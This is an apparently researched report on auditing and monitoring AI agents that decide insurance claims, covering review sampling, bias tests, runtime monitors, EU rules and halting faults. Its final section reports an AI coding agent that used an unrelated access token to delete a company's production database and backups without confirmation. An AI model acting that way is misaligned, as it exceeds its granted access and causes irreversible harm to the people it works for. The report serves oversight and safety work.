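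Experts who see the agent's answer may just accept it, so in a blind re-decision they record their own answer from the original documents before seeing the agent's. A second expert can then settle any differences without knowing which answer came from the agent. But if the office rechecks only the claims where the first expert and the agent disagree, it will catch some cases where the expert wrongly marked the agent's answer as an error, but none where the expert missed an error. The second expert should therefore also receive a random share of the claims where the two agree.

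Double review, in which two experts independently decide the same claims, shows how consistent they are. Simple agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two experts each find 8 errors in 400 claims but agree on only 4 of them. They give the same verdict on 392 claims, or 98%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

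A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Two people who each marked 2% of claims as wrong at random would agree on 96.08% of all claims, so 98% agreement gives a kappa of (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. There is therefore a good deal of disagreement about which claims are wrong, despite the 98% agreement overall.

When kappa is low, either expert may be wrong, or the policy may be unclear. If the policy is unclear, the office should record the claim as disputed and clarify the rule. Experts may also agree because they learned the same wrong interpretation, so a high kappa doesn't prove that their decisions are accurate. Double review also reduces the number of claims the office can check. If it has time for 400 reviews and two people decide the same 40 claims, it can review only 360 different claims.

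Planted errors test reviewers' attention more directly. Airport X-ray systems insert images of weapons into scans of real bags and then tell the screener whether they noticed the threat. If reviewers who check the agent's work catch 18 of 24 planted errors, their catch rate is about 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 92%. This method doesn't work for experts who re-decide claims without seeing the agent's answer, so the office would have to test them with old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows.

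The planted errors must resemble real ones. Reviewers who catch an obvious error, such as a payment of 19,000 euros for a cracked phone, may still miss a subtle one, such as an excess counted over the wrong twelve months. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected.

Yin and colleagues also give an economic reason for planting errors. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful check at 1 euro, and the check catches half of the agent's errors. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, checking corrects only one claim in 100, so a reviewer paid for correct answers would need 100 euros for each one to make the effort worthwhile. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2%, the payment would have to be 1,000 euros. They prove that any payment based only on accuracy has to grow without limit as the AI improves, although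 some payment schemes grow more slowly than this one.

If 5% of claims contain planted errors, a 40-euro bonus for each one caught makes the same effort worthwhile, however good the agent is. The average cost is about 1 euro per claim. The model assumes reviewers calculate their pay this way, and many insurance staff would probably check claims carefully without a bonus. But it shows why a reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of effort.

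### Food-assistance quality control in the United States

The United States has long checked routine decisions in its food-assistance programme, SNAP (formerly food stamps), by reviewing a sample of them. The federal government has paid for the benefits, while states decide who is eligible and how much each household receives. Caseworkers make the decisions, not AI agents, but the programme has the same problem as the claims office on a much larger scale.

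Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP benefits, and its reviewers check whether the amounts were right. APHSA's *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from an association of state human services agencies, gives the total as about 1,000 cases per state each year. Federal reviewers from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then recheck some of those cases. The minimum is normally 150 to 400 per state, depending on the size of the state's sample, according to eCFR's *Federal monitoring*, a section of the federal regulations. If a state disagrees with the federal finding on a case, it can ask an arbitrator who did not take part in the review to decide.

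Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) report in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that states reviewed 45,467 cases in fiscal 2023, out of a caseload of 22.2 million households. They say federal reviewers check about a third of the sampled cases, while USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* puts the share at about half.

The SNAP payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments, divided by all benefits paid, so it measures money rather than cases. In fiscal 2026, an error counts only if it exceeds $58. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, from the Washington think tank CBPP, gives an overpayment rate of 9.28% and an underpayment rate of 1.33%. Most errors are unintentional mistakes by the state or the household, so these figures are not fraud rates.

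The payment error rate doesn't count eligible households that were wrongly refused. States and USDA review a separate sample of refusals, but the results don't affect the penalties for payment errors. Corinth (2026) calculates in *Paying for Payment Errors* that a state gains from enrolling a household only if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. States therefore have a financial reason to turn away people with complicated incomes, though this alone doesn't show that they do. An insurer that sampled only payments would learn nothing about wrongful refusals.

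To combine the state and federal reviews, USDA uses a formula set out in eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*:

corrected average = *y* + *b* × (*X* − *x*)

*y* is the average overpayment that federal reviewers found in their subsample, *x* is the average that state reviewers found in the same cases, and *X* is the average that state reviewers found in the whole sample. The number *b* measures how closely federal findings follow state findings. If *y* is 12 dollars, *x* is 9, *X* is 10 and *b* is 1, the corrected average is 13 dollars. If the average benefit is 200 dollars, the overpayment rate is 6.5%. The calculation is the same as in prediction-powered inference, with state reviewers in place of the automated checker.

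### How states biased their own samples

State agencies can lose money for high error rates, and for years USDA also paid them bonuses for low or improved rates. In 2015, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that in all eight states it examined, consultants or review committees had tried to reduce or remove individual errors before the state reported them.

When a reviewer found an overpayment, colleagues looked for something to offset it, such as medical or childcare costs that the household had never reported. They might also average a person's income over more pay slips, hoping for a more favourable result. One state sent 53 error cases to its committee, which reduced or removed 16 of the errors, and the state's reported error rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%. Cases that reviewers had initially judged correct did not receive the same scrutiny, so the extra review could only lower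 the rate.

Seven of the eight states had hired a consultant. Their reported rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before the hiring to the year after, and Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. USDA's food-assistance agency objected that other changes might have contributed. States may also have sought help after an unusually bad year, when some improvement was likely anyway. But the inspector general also had contracts, case notes and the consultants' own advice, which are stronger evidence of bias than the fall in rates.

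Wisconsin later agreed to pay nearly $7 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*, the state's health department admitted discouraging people from cooperating so that it could drop their error cases from the sample. It also admitted asking leading questions, applying rules selectively, giving error cases extra scrutiny, disputing every difference with federal reviewers, and leaving out documents that those reviewers could have used.

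The Department of Justice's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million* reports that the government had by then reached nine settlements, eight of them with state agencies, and recovered over 67 million dollars. Tennessee's settlement resolved allegations without a finding of liability. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports that a wider review found data quality problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, and that USDA could not calculate a national error rate for fiscal 2015.

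### When the audited party controls the audit

The federal reviews should have corrected the states' bias, but they relied heavily on material the states chose to send. The inspector general examined 60 cases and found that none had received a full, independent federal review. In 27 of them, the state's findings were unsupported, questionable or inaccurate. If federal reviewers see only the state's version of a case, *y* contains some of the same bias as *x*, and the formula can't remove it.

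Dropping a small number of cases can do even more damage if those cases contain errors. Suppose a state samples 1,000 cases with the same benefit, and 60 are wrong by the full amount, so the error rate is 6%. If the state drops 30 of the wrong cases, the rate falls to 3.1%. Federal rules add a penalty when a state completes less than 98% of its sample, but with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, the penalty here would be less than 0.1 points.

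The inspector general recommended that USDA consider a single tier of review, run by the federal agency or an independent third party. An expert panel had proposed federal-only reviews in 1987, because state reviewers had to report errors that could cost their own employer money. USDA still uses two tiers, and states will soon have more money at risk. From October 2027, most states will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of benefits if their error rate is 6% or more.

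Bauer and Schanzenbach show that even an honest sample is too small to place a state reliably in a penalty band. The typical 95% interval for a state's rate is about 4.4 percentage points wide, while the middle bands are 2 points wide. A state measured at 8.5% would owe twice as much as one measured at 7.1%, although the difference could be due to sampling error. An older penalty, still in force, allows for this uncertainty by requiring strong statistical evidence of a high rate in two consecutive years.

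A claims office would face the same difficulty if it fined its AI supplier whenever a weekly sample of 400 claims contained more than 8 errors. A supplier whose true error rate was exactly 2% would pay the fine in about four weeks out of ten. The fine would also give the supplier a reason to argue over every error, so the office shouldn't let it choose the claims, drop any of them or rule on disputes. A claims manager whose bonus depends on the error rate shouldn't do these things either.

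Someone outside the claims team could draw the sample from the full list of payments and refusals and give the experts the original documents. The office should keep each expert's first answer, even if someone later overturns it, and report every unfinished review. If experts complete 380 of 400 reviews and find 8 errors, the estimated error rate is 2.1%, but if the decisions on the other 20 claims were all wrong, the rate for the full sample would be 7%.

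## Detecting systematic bias in running decisions

An audit sample can give an accurate overall error rate without showing who is affected by the errors. Systematic bias is a persistent pattern of errors, intentional or not, such as wrongly refusing claims with handwritten receipts. If the agents wrongly refuse three customers of the same repair shop one Monday, that may be chance.

### Unequal approvals and unequal errors

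People often look for bias by comparing approval rates, which can mislead. Suppose the insurer sells phone cover both online and through shops.

| | Bought online | Bought in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims | 900 | 600 |
| Valid claims refused | 18 (2%) | 12 (2%) |
| Invalid claims paid | 2 (2%) | 8 (2%) |
| Claims approved | 884 (88.4%) | 596 (59.6%) |
| Refusals that were wrong | 18 of 116 (15.5%) | 12 of 404 (3.0%) |

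The approval rates differ by almost 29 percentage points, yet a customer with a valid claim has the same 2% chance of a wrongful refusal in either group. Something other than the agents' decisions may have caused the gap. For instance, shop staff may have told customers that the policy covers lost phones when it doesn't. If the office forced both approval rates to 75%, the agents would have to refuse at least 150 valid online claims and pay at least 150 invalid shop claims.

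Equal approval rates can also hide bias. Suppose the agents handle 1,000 online claims and 1,000 shop claims, and 800 in each group are valid. If the agents decide every online claim correctly but refuse 100 valid shop claims and pay 100 invalid ones, they approve 80% of both groups.

Different error rates can also give conflicting results, as the last row of the table shows. When groups differ in their share of valid claims and the agents make mistakes, the office generally can't equalise both the share of valid claims refused and the share of refusals that are wrong between groups. The share of valid claims refused is more relevant to customers who are owed money.

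Approval rates are still useful for finding groups worth examining, because the office can calculate them across all claims without expert review. They can also expose an unfair policy that expert review would miss. If the policy bars handwritten receipts, experts who apply it will agree with the agents' refusals and find no errors.

### A group hidden in a good average

Suppose 5% of claimants send handwritten receipts. The agents wrongly refuse 12% of their claims and 1.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate of wrongful refusals is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 1.5%, or about 2%, which looks no worse than before. But each week, about 60 of the 500 claimants with handwritten receipts lose money they are owed.

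| How staff spend 400 reviews | Handwritten claims reviewed | Wrong refusals they can expect to find among them | 95% interval around 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all claims | 20 | 2.4 | ± 14 points |
| 150 reserved for handwritten claims | 150 | 18 | ± 5 points |

With a random sample, staff have a 29% chance of finding at most one wrong refusal in the group, which would hardly attract attention. Reserving 150 reviews for the group makes the problem obvious. This leaves 250 reviews for everyone else, and because the sample is stratified, the office has to weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

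The office can only reserve reviews for a group if it already suspects that bias affects that group. Approval rates, complaints and reruns of disputed claims can all help it identify such groups.

### The two-proportion test

To judge whether two error rates differ by more than chance, statisticians often use a two-proportion test. If reviewers find error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ claims, and *p* is the error rate in both samples combined, the test calculates

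*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Suppose staff find 18 errors in 150 handwritten claims and 4 in 250 other claims. The error rates are 12% and 1.6%, the combined rate is 5.5%, and *z* is 4.4. If the true rates were equal, *z* would fall beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time and beyond ±4.4 about once in 100,000 times.

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose a test of this kind for AI agents. It compares each customer segment with all the others. They haven't yet evaluated their system empirically, and the test has several well-known weaknesses.

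The formula is unreliable when errors are few. If a random sample contained 2 errors in 20 handwritten claims and 6 in 380 others, *z* would be 2.6, which looks convincing. But if 8 errors fell at random among the 400 claims, at least 2 would land among the 20 handwritten ones 5.6% of the time. An exact test calculates this kind of probability directly.

The test also assumes that cases are independent. Suppose the 150 handwritten claims come from 15 repair shops, with ten claims each. If one shop's handwriting is hard to read, the agents may get most of its claims wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between claims from the same shop, the 150 claims provide only as much information as about 41 independent ones (150 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). If the same correction applied to the other group, *z* would fall from 4.4 to 2.3.

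Testing many groups produces false alarms. If the office tests 40 groups at the 5% level and none has a real problem, it can expect two alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of groups, so flagging any one group requires much stronger evidence.

Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a week when nothing is wrong. Over a year of 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. The office could instead test the running total of reviews each week. Successive tests would then share data, so the chance of a false alarm would grow more slowly, but it would still grow. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test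 in this way is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

### Tests that allow continual checking

An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often people look at the results. Zhou and colleagues explain such tests as a series of bets against the claim that the system works well enough. For handwritten receipts, the office could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim to test, which is that the agents wrongly refuse at most 2% of these customers.
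2. Choose a rival rate to bet on, such as 12%, before seeing the next result.
3. Start with an imaginary stake of 1 euro. After each wrong refusal, multiply it by 0.12 / 0.02, or 6. After each correct decision, multiply it by 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.9.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20 euros, which is 1 divided by the 5% limit on false alarms.

| Reviews so far | Results since the previous row | Stake in euros |
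|---|---|---|
| 5 | Five correct | 0.58 |
| 6 | One wrong | 3.50 |
| 14 | Eight correct | 1.48 |
| 15 | One wrong | 8.88 |
| 22 | Seven correct | 4.18 |
| 23 | One wrong | 25.09 |

The third error, at the 23rd review, sets off the alarm. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the stake would on average stay the same after each review, because 0.02 × 6 + 0.98 × 0.898 is 1. If the rate were lower, the stake would shrink on average. By Ville's inequality, a player who starts such a game with 1 euro has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. The office can therefore check after every review, stop early or carry on for a year. It can also use what it has already found to choose which group to examine next, provided it places each bet before seeing the result.

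Testing 40 groups at once means raising the alarm level from 20 to 800 euros, but reaching the higher level takes only a little more than twice as many reviews. If the true rate is 12%, the stake typically grows by about 13% per review, so it takes roughly 25 reviews to reach 20 euros and 56 to reach 800.

A poor choice of rival rate can make the test miss real bias. If the agents wrongly refused 5% of the group, a bet on 12% would tend to lose money, even though 5% is well above the permitted 2%. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested a version that updates the rival rate from earlier reviews. Another version divides the stake among possible starting dates, in case the fault appears late or the auditor needs time to find it. In their simulations, a test combining both methods was the most likely of the adaptive tests to find a fault.

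They also tried the method on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to select notes from those with lower agreement. Some of their tests needed as few as 20 observations to reach a conclusion, though an auditor who already knows where to look has a large advantage.

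The second test in their framework is whether the system has passed the audit. Under fixed sampling plans, the system often passed even though the researchers had built a fault into it. It had passed that audit, but the audit didn't cover the cases where the fault would show. Likewise, a claims office that tests only age groups could get a clean result and miss a bias involving handwritten receipts.

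### Runtime fairness monitors

A runtime fairness monitor is a program that updates an estimate of fairness as each decision arrives. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe monitors that give this estimate as an interval, such as "between 1% and 4%", with either a pointwise or a uniform guarantee. A pointwise guarantee means that the interval has, say, a 95% chance of being right at any given moment, but it will almost certainly be wrong at some point in an endless run. A uniform guarantee means that there is a 95% chance that every interval in the run is right. An office that plans to act whenever the monitor shows a problem needs the uniform guarantee, which requires wider intervals.

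The office also has to choose what the monitor measures. The simplest option is the average of all decisions so far, but this average changes more slowly as decisions accumulate. Suppose the agents have decided 10,000 handwritten claims and wrongly refused 1.5% of them. A software update then raises the rate to 12%. A week and 500 claims later, the average has risen only to 2%. An estimate of the current rate would show the change much sooner, but less precisely, because it relies on fewer claims.

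A monitor can count past approvals exactly, without statistics. Wrong refusals are harder to count, because someone must first establish which refusals were wrong. Cano and colleagues also show that no monitor can predict an agent's long-run behaviour without assuming something about how it might change. For example, an agent that has treated a group fairly for a million decisions could still start refusing everyone in it.

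Past decisions can also change the cases that come later. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, give the example of a bank whose loans affect its customers' credit scores. A borrower who can't repay gets a lower score, which affects later applications from the same group. Their monitor tracks the gap in average scores between two groups. It doesn't need to know the bank's lending policy, but it does need to know how much each repayment or default changes the average.

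An insurer may see fewer wrong refusals because customers have given up on claiming. If half of the customers with handwritten receipts do so, the weekly number of wrong refusals in that group falls from 60 to 30, but the rate stays at 12%. A manager who watched only the number would think the agents had improved.

### Turning complaints into group evidence

A customer who complains about a refusal usually can't tell whether others had the same experience. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to combine such reports. Their method compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone the system decides about.

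Suppose customers with handwritten receipts make up 5% of claimants but file 60 of 400 complaints, or 15%. Allowing for chance, their true share of complaints is probably at least 11.5%, or 2.3 times their share of claimants. This could mean that the agents treat these customers worse or that these customers complain more readily.

To separate the two explanations, Dai and colleagues use the number of reports per case of actual harm. If a group's share of reports is at least *β* times its share of the population, and it files at most *b* times as many reports per harm as the population overall, then

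the group's rate of harm ≥ (*β* / *b*) × the overall rate of harm.

If the office assumes that the group files at most 1.5 times as many complaints per wrong refusal as customers in general, it can conclude that the group's rate of wrong refusals is at least 2.3 / 1.5, or about 1.5 times the overall rate. In the example, the true rate is almost six times the overall rate. The complaints understate the problem because these customers complain about half as often per wrong refusal as customers in general.

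The result depends heavily on *b*, which the office can't estimate from complaints alone. If the group might file three times as many complaints per harm as others, the complaints are no longer evidence of bias. The office could estimate *b* by checking how many wrong refusals in its audit sample led to complaints. It also has to watch for false reports, such as when a repair shop encourages all its customers to complain.

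Because complaints arrive one at a time, Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, and they also correct for the number of groups. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, their method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data originally used to identify them. It can't find groups that don't complain, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the agents are fair.

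### Changing only the name

In a paired test, the office gives the agents two versions of a claim that are identical except for one detail, such as the customer's name. The office doesn't need to know the correct decision, because a difference between the two decisions is evidence that the detail matters. It also doesn't need to know its real customers' ethnicity.

Suppose the office runs 200 pairs in a test system. The agents make the same decision on both versions of 180 claims. In the other 20 pairs, they refuse only the version with a Turkish name 16 times and only the version with a German name 4 times. If names had no effect, those 20 pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen about 1% of the time. A single pair can't establish bias, because language models can give different answers to the same input. The test works best with borderline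 claims, since the agents will probably pay an obviously valid claim whatever the name.

Researchers have long used this method to study employers. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a landmark 2004 experiment in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. But they warn that people don't always associate a name with the same group, so in their own experiment they added memberships of student and cultural associations to make candidates' backgrounds clearer. A name can also suggest age or social class, so even a clear difference in outcomes doesn't show exactly what the agent responded to.

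Paired tests that change only the name miss bias that works through other details of a case. If members of an ethnic minority often use small repair shops that write receipts by hand, the agents may refuse them more often because of the receipts, even if their names have no effect. A paired test would detect this only if it changed the receipt.

### Refusals whose correct outcome stays unknown

When a bank refuses a loan, it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid. Even if 95% of approved borrowers in each of two groups repay, the bank might have refused many reliable people in one group and very few in the other.

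Insurers have less of a problem, because an expert can often reassess a refused claim from the file. But some files don't contain enough evidence. Suppose experts examine 100 refusals and find that 68 were right and 12 wrong, but can't settle the other 20. The true share of wrong refusals is between 12% and 32%. Leaving out the unsettled cases gives 15%, which is a fair estimate only if those cases resemble the rest. Customers who can't produce a typed invoice may well be overrepresented among them.

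The office could narrow the range by contacting a random sample of these customers and their repair shops. A bank could grant loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse. This costs money, and applicants who can't repay may end up worse off, so it is easier to justify for small loans.

Without such checks, a system can reinforce its own bias. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop in which scarce data about a group leads to stricter thresholds and more blocked actions. The system then records the blocks as further anomalies, which seem to justify the strict thresholds. The same could happen to customers with handwritten receipts if the claims office trains a fraud score on past refusals without checking whether they were right.

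### Missing group data and the 2026 EU change

An insurer knows which customers sent handwritten receipts but usually not their ethnicity or religion. It could guess from names or postcodes, but wrong guesses would make the measured difference between groups smaller than the real one. Suppose the agents wrongly refuse 12% of one ethnic group and 1.5% of everyone else, and only half of the people the insurer assigns to that group belong to it. The measured rate for the group would be 6.75%. The insurer could ask customers directly, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

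EU law treats data on matters such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as "special categories" and restricts their use. Sex and age are not on that list. The AI Act originally allowed developers of high-risk AI systems to process special-category data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. As the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, this permission did not extend to anyone else.

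That changed with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A new Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. The reason given in the law is that organisations using a system can also cause bias, and that bias can occur in systems that aren't high-risk. A claims office could therefore use the permission directly, without depending on its AI supplier.

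The conditions are demanding. Processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The office must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough;
- pseudonymise the data, limit its reuse and control who can access it;
- keep other parties from receiving or accessing it;
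- delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed the data.

The European Commission had proposed a test of "necessity", which Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both raised to "strict necessity", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended allowing such processing only where the risk of harm from bias is sufficiently serious, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

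These conditions affect which tests the office should try first. Paired tests with invented customers need no sensitive data, so if they reveal the problem, the office will struggle to show that it also needs real customers' ethnicity. The ban on access by other parties seems to make it difficult to give the data to an outside auditor, who might have to work with results the office has calculated. The deletion rule protects customers, but the office may have to collect data again to check whether the bias has returned. Under Article 4a, the extended permission creates no obligation to look for bias, so an office that prefers not to know about bias can choose not to use these data.

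### Whether a human reviewer corrects the bias

Two experiments on hiring and lending give good reasons to doubt that a person who makes the final decision will correct a biased AI, although organisations often assume so.

| | European Commission experiment | US hiring experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany | 528 people recruited online |
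| Task | Choose between two applicants, 12 times | Choose three of five candidates, four times |
| Warning about bias | Yes | No |
| Choices without AI | Favoured women and Germans | No significant racial preference |
| Choices with biased AI | Shifted towards men and Germans | Followed the AI's preference, up to about 90% of the time |

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the European experiment. The researchers first had 528 people add numbers under time pressure and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train AI models that predicted how applicants would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models left both out. The professionals then chose applicants without AI, with a fair AI or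 with a generic one, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

The professionals followed the two kinds of AI equally often, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

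Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, rather than automation bias. But even the AI's weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The fair AI did not remove the bias in favour of Germans. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI, so human review added the reviewers' bias without removing the AI's.

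In the American experiment, people followed the AI much more closely. Wilson and colleagues showed participants four qualified candidates, two white and two from another racial group, and one unqualified candidate. They simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias. For high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time without AI, 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations.

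Participants who considered the recommendations poor were still affected by some of them. First taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

The qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was not an obvious mistake in any single choice. This may explain part of the difference between the experiments, since people with no strong reason to prefer either candidate can use the AI to break the tie. It also makes the American result especially relevant to systematic bias, because a reviewer could defend each choice on its own.

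Neither experiment studied insurance claims, where a written policy usually determines the right answer. A claims reviewer also has fifteen minutes for a file, while Wilson and colleagues gave people four minutes for five CVs. Better rules and more time might help. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European participants, interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and more time would not change that.

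EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. For the claims office, this means testing final decisions as well as the agents' proposals. Suppose reviewers correct 40% of wrong refusals for customers with typed receipts but only 20% for those with handwritten ones. The rate of wrong refusals then falls from 1.5% to 0.9% for typed receipts and from 12% to 9.6% for handwritten ones. Both rates are lower, but the handwritten group's rate is now almost 11 times the typed group's, up from 8 times before review.

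### One model in many offices

A customer refused by one office can often try another, but that helps less if every office uses the same model. Suppose 10,000 people each make five valid claims for different items, each to a different insurer, and each insurer wrongly refuses 2% of the claims it receives.

| | Insurers make independent errors | Insurers make identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
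| People refused at least once | About 961 | 200 |
| People refused by all five | Almost certainly none | 200 |

When insurers all make the same errors, fewer people are affected than when their errors are independent, but those people never get paid. Each insurer's own audit would show a 2% error rate in either case, so no insurer could detect the difference alone. The consequences are worse for jobs or loans, where being refused everywhere can leave someone without work or credit.

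Real offices would fall somewhere between these extremes. Their policies, instructions and document requirements differ, so even the same model won't make exactly the same mistakes in every office. Using models from several suppliers should reduce the overlap further, but highly accurate models may still share many errors, as with automated checkers.

The offices could look for shared errors without exchanging customer data. Each could give its agents the same 1,000 invented claims, all valid, and report which ones they refused. If each office refused 20 claims independently, any two offices would share fewer than one refusal on average. If the same 15 claims appeared on all five lists, that would be strong evidence of a shared fault, and those claims might show what caused it. Customers would still need a way to appeal to a person who decides from the original documents, because another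 agent running on the same model would probably refuse them again.

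## Stopping a fault and correcting past decisions

An office that discovers its agents have repeated a mistake has to stop them, reverse their wrong decisions and put each affected customer's case right. Stopping the agents prevents further wrong decisions but leaves the earlier ones in force. Reversing a decision could mean paying a repair bill that an agent refused. Putting the case right can take more than that, because the customer may have borrowed money for the repair, or the refusal may count against their next claim.

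The damage a fault does before anyone stops it is roughly

harm = excess error rate × cases per week × weeks of delay

Wrongly refusing 12% of the 500 handwritten claims each week, instead of 1.5%, adds about 52 wrongful refusals a week, or 630 in twelve weeks.

However, the office owes money to more than 630 people. At a rate of 12%, the agents wrongly refuse 720 claims in twelve weeks, and nobody can tell which 90 the agents would have refused anyway. The formula also gives a refusal from last week the same weight as one from three months ago, although the earlier customer has waited much longer for the money.

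The delay in stopping a fault includes the time it takes to notice it, decide what to do and make the change. If the office notices the fault within a week, spends ten weeks deciding what to do and takes another week to switch the agents off, faster detection could save at most one of those twelve weeks.

### Limits on how far a fault spreads

In a staged release, a new version of the agent decides a small share of cases first. If it gets 5% of the claims, it handles about 25 handwritten ones a week, and the fault causes two or three extra wrongful refusals instead of 52. So few errors are hard to spot. To make them easier to find, the office can have the old version decide the same 500 claims in a test system, then ask staff to examine the claims on which the two disagree. This won't reveal a fault that both versions share.

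IBM describes a faulty cloud release that it had sent only to its Sydney region and halted there. Staging the release reduced the number of people affected, but some customers still lost data. A claims office should choose its 5% at random rather than by region, since one region may have few repair shops that write receipts by hand.

Delaying a decision's effect helps only if a check takes place during the delay. For about six weeks in spring 2020, a sequencing error let the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency pay some claims before its fraud-screening program had processed them. The agency fixed this by running the program before payment. The claims office could hold refusal letters for two days while a program checks for an unusual increase in refusals.

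Spending limits cap the damage from wrongful payments but not from wrongful refusals, so the office also needs a threshold for refusals. Suppose the agents normally refuse about 68 handwritten claims a week, 60 of them correctly, and the fault raises the total to 120. A rule that suspends refusals after 90 in a week would take effect on the fourth working day, without any expert review. However, a storm that brought in many more claims could also trigger the rule. An alarm from a sequential bias test is better evidence of a fault, but the test takes up reviewers' time.

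The office should decide in advance what the threshold is and what happens when the agents reach it. Otherwise, people who depend on the agents will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the figure. Automatic rules catch only the faults that somebody foresaw, so a named person needs the authority to stop the work, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person shouldn't need consent from the AI supplier or from a manager whose targets depend on the agents.

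### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Some actions happen too fast for anyone to stop. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent made by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental firms. Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It had a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file, and the token also allowed it to delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds and required no human confirmation.

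PocketOS lost its backups along with its live data because both were on the same volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026). The company could review what had happened, but that didn't restore the data, and its staff began rebuilding records by hand.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, already had a safeguard that would have helped. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through its API took effect immediately. Eleven days before this incident, another customer had lost a database through the same API. A Railway employee replied in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the 48-hour window applied only to the website, but the gap remained open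 for other customers.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover PocketOS's database, but had restored it by 27 April, apparently in full. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters and now delays all deletions by 48 hours. PocketOS therefore recovered its data because its host had taken precautions. Backups may not help if an agent sends money to a fraudster or publishes medical records.

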